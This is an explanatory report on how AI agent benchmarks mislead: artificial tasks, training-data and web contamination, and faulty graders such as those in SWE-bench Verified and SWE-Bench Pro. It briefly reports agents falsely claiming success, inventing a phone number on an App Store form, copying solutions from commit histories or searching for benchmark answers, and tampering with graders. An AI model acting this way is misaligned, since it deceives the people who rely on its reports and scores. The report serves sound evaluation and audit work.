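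Mistakes in a simulation harm nobody, and a grader that checks only the requested result will miss damage the agent does elsewhere. Unlike such graders, AppWorld's tests also fail an agent that makes changes nobody asked for. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use from XLANG Lab and collaborators, adds separate safety checks to some of its tasks. In one of these tasks, an agent uploaded code to GitLab as requested, but the files included a secret access key.

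Finally, benchmark tasks are short. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, while professional projects can take days or weeks. During a project that long, an agent has to remember earlier decisions, notice new information, and catch mistakes before they spoil later work.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

The cleanest comparison between a benchmark and real work keeps the tasks the same and changes only the standard of success. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified. METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in the benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and decided whether they would merge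 each one or request changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent with human work too, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

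Even after this adjustment, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the benchmark's test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some only had stylistic problems or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the bug or broke other code.

The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margin of error suggests, because METR calculated that margin as if the 68% acceptance rate for human patches were exact. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. At 55%, the gap would be smaller but still roughly 17 points.

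The reviewers also worked in artificial conditions. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. The study therefore shows that a SWE-bench score overstates how much of the models' first-attempt work a project could use. It does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, since METR thinks that better prompts or feedback could fix many of the problems. METR also found that merge rates had improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do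 better.

### Web agents on live sites

WebVoyager, another web benchmark, uses live websites, and several developers had reported success rates near 90% on it. However, it covers only 15 sites, and a language model wrote many of its tasks. To test how demanding it was, Xue and colleagues used an agent that could only enter a Google query and open one of the results. This agent solved 51% of 100 sampled tasks. A live environment can therefore still be narrow if its tasks require little of the agent.

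Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. The search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones. They then ran six full web agents, and at least two people judged each result. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%, and the best was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

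The fall from around 90% has several causes. The new tasks were harder, and the researchers told agents not to use Google. They also found that WebVoyager's automatic judge often marked tasks as completed when agents falsely reported success. The study is good evidence that the earlier scores were misleading, but it cannot separate the effect of realistic websites from those of harder tasks and stricter grading.

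### Longer and more open-ended work

Some newer benchmarks include much more of what simulations usually leave out. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent claims travel expenses through an old web portal. It has to follow a guide, match receipts to bank records, find an employee number in an earlier report, respond to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

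In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these tasks, compared with 83.5% on a version of the original benchmark. The higher score may be accurate for the shorter, easier work it measured, but it would have badly misled a company that took it as evidence that an agent could handle an afternoon of office work. Agents usually managed the individual actions but failed because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking, or did not check their results. No model in the breakdown by length completed any task estimated to take more than 163 minutes.

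Later models have narrowed the gap. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7% of the tasks, although Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an average partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best partial score in June was 54.8% on the full set. These figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that agents can go from failing most long tasks to completing nearly half of them within months.

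EverydayBench tests shorter but more open-ended work on the live web. Its 77 tasks include choosing products, planning trips and preparing documents. Huang and colleagues set the criteria for success in advance but did not fix the answer. Code checks details such as arithmetic and file format, and a language model checks whether the web pages an agent cites support its claims. A model then rates each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, an agent must score at least 85% overall, with no part rated below 3.

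Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best result, 54.55%. Across 23 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, 32.3% of trials passed. The researchers repeated any trial that crashed or timed out, so the scores leave out some failures that users would experience. The strongest agents' most common research fault was making claims that went beyond their sources. For instance, Opus 5.5 suggested a rewards scheme to a bookstore and cited a page that supported only part of it. Agents also sometimes left important findings out of the final document.

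Research is even more open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), evaluators gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what would be publishable and struggled to abandon approaches that weren't working. Two papers are too few to support a general conclusion, and authors may favor approaches that resemble their own. But a benchmark that tested only the engineering would not have shown the agents' lack of progress on the research questions.

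### The price of realism

A live test is hard to repeat because its environment changes. Huang and colleagues graded the same set of finished EverydayBench results several times. The average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, as prices and other details on the cited pages changed. When they reran three agents a month apart and graded the new results promptly, the scores did not systematically fall and the agents' ranking stayed the same. Researchers can therefore use live benchmarks to compare agents tested at about the same time, but comparisons between this year's agents and last year's are less reliable. Xue and colleagues promise to replace any task that stops working with one of similar difficulty, which keeps the benchmark usable but changes its contents.

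Open-ended results are also harder to grade. EverydayBench's automatic judge agreed with human raters at 0.63 when it scored parts of the results, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two human raters agreed with each other at only 0.64. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the difficulty of judging quality and would remain if people did the grading.

Running all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks once with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $7,800, at the reported $72 per task.

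Open-world evaluations, as described in *Open-World Evaluations*, are at the far end. They consist of one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help with incidental obstacles, and researchers study the transcript closely. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

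People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which forgot where to find its login details. The other four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. An automated benchmark might have counted these as failures and understated what the agent could do. The transcript also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number, which no one could have seen from the successful outcome alone. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

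A single run like this can show that something is possible, which is useful as an early warning, in this case that app stores may soon have to handle large numbers of submissions from agents. But one success in one trial is compatible with any true success rate above 5%, at the 95% confidence level, so it cannot show how reliable the agent is or whether another agent would do better. Live tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. The researchers stopped their two practice runs before submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue.

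Benchmark developers can avoid some of these problems by simulating more of what makes real work difficult. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own versions of 31 web services, which lets it send new messages during a task and restore the same starting point for every agent. It also simulates a user who answers the agent's questions. But the set of sites is still limited, so developers can tailor their agents to those sites.

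*AI Agents That Matter* suggests running leading agents both on the benchmark and on the real tasks it imitates. For a shopping benchmark, that could mean shopping on Amazon. METR's study applies a similar idea to SWE-bench. If the results agree, a developer can use the cheaper benchmark for daily work and repeat the real tasks occasionally. If they differ, a buyer would learn more from a few dozen of its own tasks, graded by the people who normally do them, than from another few hundred simulated ones.

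## Contamination from training data and from the open web

Contamination can happen in three ways. The model may have learned a task or its solution from its *training data*. The *test environment* may contain the solution, for example in a file that the evaluator forgot to remove. The agent may also find the answer on the *open web* during the test.

A model that answers questions without tools can get leaked answers only from its training data. An agent can also find them in the test environment or on the web, because it can open files and visit websites. Opening an answer file leaves a record in the agent's transcript, but a solution written from memory can look just like one the agent worked out. An agent may also remember an answer and use the web only to confirm it, a possibility that *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates.

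SWE-bench is exposed to contamination in three ways. Its bugs and their fixes are public on GitHub, where many AI developers collect training data. The agent works in a copy of a project whose later history includes the fix. If the agent has internet access, it can also look up the fix online.

### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task is to add an option that stops certain Django web forms from creating new database records. A programmer could give this option any name, but the hidden tests pass only if the parameter is called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require.

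GPT-5.2 used the right name for the parameter, `edit_only`, which Django introduced in version 4.1. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, perhaps added in version 4.1 or 4.2. It also identified the code as a development version of 4.1, where the parameter might not exist yet, so the model added it.

OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, so GPT-5.2 may never have seen this task as part of SWE-bench. An experienced Django user might also have known the name. The success is still poor evidence of skill at repairing unfamiliar code, because the agent passed by knowing how the project later changed.

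To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, reference solution and hidden tests. It had 15 turns per task and could change its approach in response to the answers.

After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Only new information counted, because GPT-5 knew the solution and could have given it away. A second judge checked the strong cases for hints from GPT-5, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

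All three models recalled details of some tasks. Given a task's ID and part of a sentence from its description, GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix that skips a database query if the username or password is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a corrected rule for valid usernames.

### What recall does and does not show

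A model is very unlikely to guess a programmer's comment word for word, so these examples are strong evidence that the material was in the training data. They do not show how much it raised the models' scores. A model that can recite a two-line fix may also be able to work it out, and one that recalls a solution under persistent questioning may not do so when it sees only the bug report. A model that fails to recite a solution may still have an advantage, because it may remember which function needed changing.

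The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. But it may have solved some by a lucky guess, and memory may have helped it with other tasks, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger. OpenAI says it found evidence that exposure made models more likely to succeed, but it gives only examples and does not compare success rates. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI also did not publish its findings for each task.

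A better way to estimate the gain is to compare a model's results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming problems. Models did better on the problems most similar to training data than on the least similar, with a gap of 32% to 62.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because problems that appear often in training data may also be easier.

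Rewriting the same questions allows a closer comparison. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic reports that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, appeared in its training data. Anthropic altered 100 items to change the correct answer while keeping the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals.

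This suggests that the models gained little from memorized answers. However, the altered items may have been slightly easier, and a model that had seen a chart in training could still benefit when the question changed. Still, the experiment shows why finding a test in training data is not enough to dismiss a score. Anthropic also found many images from another visual benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data, but it could not easily write comparable variants, so it left the result out of the system card.

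### Solutions left in the test environment

A software project's *commit history* records every change made to it. If an evaluator restores an earlier version of the project for a SWE-bench task but leaves the later history in the folder, an agent can find the fix there and copy it.

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped it from its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The firm replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve.

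The ranking changed substantially. OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. The change in scores does not measure the effect of copying, because the new benchmark also had different tasks. To isolate that effect, an evaluator would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the later history.

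The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization, found the same weakness when it set up its own tests. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that agents could find existing fixes in each project's history and on the web, so CAIS removed the history from the agents' copies and blocked access to GitHub. It warns that other published copies of the benchmark may still have the problem, and that more capable models may find ways around its repairs. Two evaluators can therefore report scores for the same 731 tasks even though only one has blocked access to the existing fixes.

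### Answers found during a search

A test can fairly let a research agent search the web, since looking things up is part of its job, but a problem arises when the agent finds the benchmark's own answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions and an open-source agent, Tongyi Deep Research. They distinguish search results that point to copies of the benchmark, pages that contain a question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. A page with the source is a borderline case, because a good researcher might also find the article behind a question.

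Older benchmarks leaked most. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions copied widely across the web, the agent retrieved a page containing both the question and its answer 24% of the time. These cases fell into two groups, and in the larger one the agent answered 98% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% when its search results had only pointed to copies of the benchmark.

The effect on a total score is smaller than these figures might suggest, because the agent would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway:

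points gained = share of questions leaked × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

If the agent would have answered 84% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly without the leaks, they could add at most 0.24 × 16, or just under 4 points, to its score.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores most, by up to 4%, on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That set has 149 questions, and their detector found a leaked answer for three, so the estimate depends on very few cases. They also assume that leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent scored only 62% when it had found a question's text but not its answer. Seeing the text is unlikely to have made the agent worse, so these questions were probably harder than the rest.

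Commercial agents also find leaked answers. In a sample of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical benchmark, Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60. This figure measures exposure rather than inflated accuracy, because an agent can visit such a page without relying on it.

Anthropic found similar cases on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require extensive web searches. In March 2026 it published a post about them and corrected its scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that improved checks flagged 11 answers that a team of agents had reached in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still answered eight correctly. The team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

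Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on the leaks more. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, it answered five of its 11 flagged questions correctly on the second attempt, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. These corrections are too small to affect most comparisons, but they cover only the leaks that the checks detected.

### Keeping answers out of training data

No single remedy covers all three routes. The table shows where each one helps.

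| Remedy | Training data | Test environment | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the model's training data | Yes | No | No |
| Original tasks written and kept in private | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canary strings | Partly | No | No |
| Removing later commit history | No | Yes | No |
| Blocking websites | No | No | Partly |
| Reviewing transcripts | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Comparing solutions with the reference | Partly | Partly | Partly |

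*Newer tasks* are the simplest protection against memorization. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra cites, collects programming problems by date, so evaluators can test a model using only problems published after its training data ends. If a model does much worse on these than on older problems, contamination is a likely cause, unless the newer problems are harder.

A model's training data does not always have a clear end date. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on public web pages up to May 2025, and also on data from contractors, other companies and users who had agreed to share theirs. The system card gives no end date for those other sources. Using newer tasks also doesn't stop an agent with a browser from finding answers online, since it can look up a bug that someone fixed yesterday.

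Tasks that are new to one model may be in the training data of the next, so evaluators have to keep replacing them, sometimes within months. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, between May and November 2026 the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro, its test of changes to software projects, with DeepSWE, then with FrontierCode, and then with a larger version of FrontierCode. Other parts of the index also changed. Scores from May are therefore not comparable with scores from November, although agents tested on the same version can still be compared.

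A replacement benchmark can reduce contamination without eliminating it. When OpenAI applied its probe to SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution. OpenAI later reported in an audit of the benchmark that leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Nobody has determined how much of that rise came from better programming and how much from memorized or copied solutions.

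*Private tasks* can stay useful for longer, but only if their solutions are private too. FrontierCode's 132 tasks are unpublished, but they require changes to real open-source projects, and an agent may be able to find the original change. Datacurve argues in VentureBeat that models have already seen the solutions to tasks across the whole SWE-bench family, which were taken from GitHub's public history. OpenAI recommends having experts write original tasks in private, as it did for GDPval, a test of professional work. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources, partly because trained reviewers also grade the results.

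A *canary string* is a unique piece of text that benchmark developers put in their files. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for published test files. But this filtering catches only copies that include the string. Django's release notes and the GitHub pages used to build SWE-bench existed before the benchmark, so filtering for a SWE-bench canary would leave them in the training data.

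### Keeping answers away from the agent

Evaluators can cut off internet access for a programming test, though this also stops agents from reading documentation as a human programmer would. They can't cut it off for a test of web research. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of websites and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript for signs that the agent had found the answers online. People then checked the flagged transcripts and marked confirmed cases as wrong. The first version of this process missed three cases, and correcting them lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

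Artificial Analysis now lets agents use the internet on FrontierCode but gives them zero for looking up the original solution. A program first scans each transcript for clear violations, such as opening the original pull request. Claude Opus 5.5 then judges less certain cases, such as visiting another copy of the project. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, a model reads the transcript of every successful attempt. Agents may install software and read manuals there, and an agent that searches for the solution without finding it can still pass if it solves the task itself.

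This approach keeps the test closer to ordinary work. It also lets Artificial Analysis report the share of attempts that passed the tests but that reviewers scored zero for cheating, which includes tampering with the grader as well as finding the answers.

The reviewer can also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues used a language model to detect leaked answers and compared its decisions with human reviewers' on one medical benchmark. Everything it flagged was a real leak, but it missed about one leak in six. At that rate, removing every flagged success would still leave a score slightly too high.

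### Memorization screens

Some developers look for memorization after the test by comparing agents' solutions with the reference solutions. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a Claude model to estimate the probability that each SWE-bench patch came from memory. The judging model looked for signs such as matching comments, or identical code where a programmer could have chosen another approach. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent solution would share. A separate program searched for long stretches of identical comments.

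The screen then removes suspicious tasks and recalculates the score. Suppose it flags 50 of 500 tasks. Agents A and B each solve 355 of the other 450, but A solves 45 of the flagged tasks and B solves 35, so A scores 80% overall and B scores 78%. Without the flagged tasks, both score 78.9%, so A's lead came entirely from tasks it may have memorized.

Anthropic removed a task if any attempt by any of the models looked memorized, and repeated the calculation for every possible probability cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a version with several programming languages. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its smallest lead on the full benchmarks had been 9.5 points, so at least 6 points of each lead remained.

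This is good evidence that most of the improvement did not come from memorization, but there were signs of some memorization. When Anthropic put the flagged tasks back, Opus 4.6's success rate fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult tasks that Opus 4.6 could not solve.

The screen can wrongly flag an agent that independently wrote the same short fix as a human programmer, and it can miss one that remembered the idea but expressed it differently. In one trial, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution at the end. Removing that task would discard a genuine success.

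A second score also helps only if the developer publishes it. In a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held when flagged SWE-bench tasks were excluded, but it did not give the number of tasks excluded or the scores on the rest. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave even less detail in its release of GPT-5.5, marking the SWE-Bench Pro score with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

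### Whether anyone can check a private test

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but also hides its faults. Outsiders could study the weaknesses of SWE-bench and tau-bench because the tasks and graders were public. Ganhotra objects that companies now advertise scores on internal benchmarks that nobody else can examine. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing how it had chosen or checked the tasks. It gave no results for other companies' models.

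The objection is strongest when the company that keeps the test also builds the model. It can adjust the model until the score rises, so secrecy does not even prevent overfitting. An independent organization can avoid this by keeping the tasks from developers and running the models itself. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with its tests of abstract reasoning. Anthropic cites the foundation's result of 69.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one of them.

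An organization that runs a benchmark can be only partly independent, though. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode, but the tasks come from Cognition, whose coding agent Devin is among those Artificial Analysis has tested. Even a fully independent organization may write faulty tests without outsiders noticing.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and private benchmarks. Each score should come with the results of manual reviews, any requirements that the tests assume but the task descriptions omit, the checks for leaks, and a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. A company could publish most of this without revealing its tasks. Outsiders would still have to trust its account, unless it also let an independent reviewer inspect a sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. An organization that regularly replaces its tasks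 can also publish the old ones with their graders and transcripts, so others can check the scores it has already reported.

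## Errors in grading

Even if a benchmark's tasks are realistic and its answers haven't leaked, an agent can get the wrong score because the grader misjudges its work. Some graders mostly reject correct solutions, and others mostly accept wrong ones. These mistakes affect weak and strong agents differently.

### How grader errors change a score

If an agent truly succeeds in a share *s* of trials, and the grader rejects a share *r* of correct solutions and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones, then

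recorded score = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

The table shows the scores from a grader that rejects 15% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones.

| True success rate | Recorded score | Error (points) | Share of recorded failures that are false rejections |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 25% | +5 | 4% |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 10% |
| 60% | 55% | −5 | 20% |
| 90% | 77.5% | −12.5 | 60% |
| 100% | 85% | −15 | 100% |

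If a grader rejects 15% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of wrong ones, an agent that succeeds on 60% of trials scores 55%, and one that succeeds on 90% scores 77.5%. The stronger agent's score is less accurate because that agent produces more correct solutions that the grader may reject and fewer wrong ones that it may accept. An engineer who read the stronger agent's trials marked as failures to find out what to improve would discover that 60% of them were successes.

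A grader whose only mistakes are false acceptances distorts weak agents' scores more than strong agents' scores. If it accepts 10% of wrong solutions, it raises a true success rate of 20% to 28%, but a true rate of 90% only to 91%. A grader that often rejects correct work distorts strong agents' scores more.

A score can also be correct only because grading errors cancel out. At a true success rate of 40%, the grader in the table wrongly rejects 6% of trials and wrongly accepts another 6%. The score is correct, but 12% of the verdicts are wrong, which would mislead anyone who wants to know which tasks the agent can do.

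Extra trials do not remove these errors if they come from particular tasks. A test that demands a name no agent could guess will reject correct solutions however often the agent tries. An evaluator who knows both error rates can instead rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*s* = (recorded score − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

For a recorded score of 77.5%, this gives 0.675 / 0.75 = 90%. But the estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the evaluator thought *r* was 10% instead of 15%, the estimate would be 84%.

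### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported.

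The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require a particular implementation. OpenAI calls these *narrow* tests. In 18.8%, the tests check for behavior that isn't in the task description, and OpenAI calls these *wide* tests. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has narrow tests. Pylint can draw diagrams of a project's code, and a user asked for them to show the types that programmers write next to variables. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, although that name isn't in the user's request. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and the tests in that file never run.

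The tests for one SymPy task cover more than the task description does. The only problem in the description is that `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations involving remainders, sometimes misses the solution 0. The original pull request fixed this problem and two others, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

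The audit found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model had trouble with. False rejections should be most common in such tasks, since a faulty test can make even a capable agent fail repeatedly. The other 362 tasks may also have faults. Their tests do not reject every solution, since o3 could solve these tasks consistently, but they may still accept wrong ones.

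If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%, and the best score was within three points of that. But OpenAI describes the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable, and an agent can still pass by guessing or remembering the expected details.

In 2024, three developers checked each task for the original filter, and all three passed each of these 82 tasks. A reviewer who sees the reference solution next to its tests may not notice that someone without the solution would choose another name. Failed attempts by a strong model can make the problem easier to see.

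### How common unstated requirements are

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured how often tests depend on names and file locations that agents cannot infer. Ding built a program that traces every name, path and fixed piece of text a test relies on, and applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of software development tasks. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had at least one test that depended on an unstated name or path.

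Parts of a project with one of these dependencies failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Other differences between the parts could explain some of this gap, but Ding also tested the mechanism directly by removing a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests for that part no longer compiled. An agent can therefore fail every test in the group because of one missing name, even if the rest of its code works.

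How often this problem occurs depends on how developers write the benchmark. In four other benchmarks, Ding found it in at least a third of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries, but in almost none when the developers had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. Developers can repair an existing task by adding the missing name to its description, and Ding has published such additions. This keeps the task in the benchmark but gives the agent a hint about the solution.

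Evaluators can prevent some false rejections with a clearer prompt. Epoch AI tells models not to change a project's tests, because the harness will use the original ones. Without this instruction, a model might reorganize the code in a sensible way and still fail the original tests.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken.

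An automated filter first compared the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, agents based on its Codex coding system explored each project, ran tests and examined common failures. A researcher read their reports and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

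OpenAI sorts the faults into four main types:

- Overly strict tests demand a particular implementation that the description does not specify.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Misleading descriptions point the agent toward behavior that the tests reject.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

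The Decoder gives an example of a misleading description from OpenLibrary, an online library catalog. The description asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Both reviews covered only the tasks that the first filter had flagged, so any faults in the other 445 remain uncounted. The engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Agents may be worse at noticing what a test fails to check. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish task-by-task findings for this audit either, so others cannot exclude the broken tasks and recalculate scores.

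OpenAI has a stake in the result because its models compete on this benchmark. The audit came out as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scale AI, which developed SWE-Bench Pro, does not appear to have replied publicly.

The company Datacurve had already reported similar problems. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the patches the model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, had error rates of 1.1% and 0.3% in the same comparison. Datacurve was promoting DeepSWE as an alternative, and its sample was small, but its conclusion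 about SWE-Bench Pro agrees with OpenAI's.

### How models could score 80.3% on a faulty benchmark

The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, although about 30% of those tasks were broken. They must have passed some of the broken tasks, because failing all of them would have limited their scores to roughly 70%.

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agent review's stricter count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56.

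Some of these passes are due to low-coverage tests, which make tasks easier. The engineers identified low coverage as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault.

Those faults do not always make a task impossible. An agent can pass an overly strict test by choosing the expected name, either by luck or by following the style of nearby code. It may also remember the original solution or find it in the project's history. OpenAI's audit does not determine how many passes happened in each way, so adding or subtracting 30 points would not correct the 80.3%.

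This also shows why a single pair of error rates may not fit every agent. With Datacurve's rates of 24% and 8.5%, even a perfect agent would score only 76% on average. The best models scored higher, so either Datacurve's estimate is too high for the full benchmark or these models were better at matching what the tests required.

### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers can find false acceptances by writing additional tests and running them on patches that have already passed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to locate the relevant code and write new tests for each SWE-bench task. They ran these tests on both the reference solution and the agents' patches. If the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed a mistake.

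One study found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. Across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark, the study counted 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had recorded as passing. Some of these passed because the software that reads the test results was faulty, rather than because the tests were weak.

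*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found many more. Its method first has GPT-5 write new tests from the issue, the reference solution and the original tests. It rewrites tests that seem tied to one solution, then adds others for relevant lines of code that the tests never run. Next, GPT-5 writes deliberately wrong solutions that still pass the original tests, and the method adds tests to catch them. It also loosens any test that rejects a different but equivalent solution.

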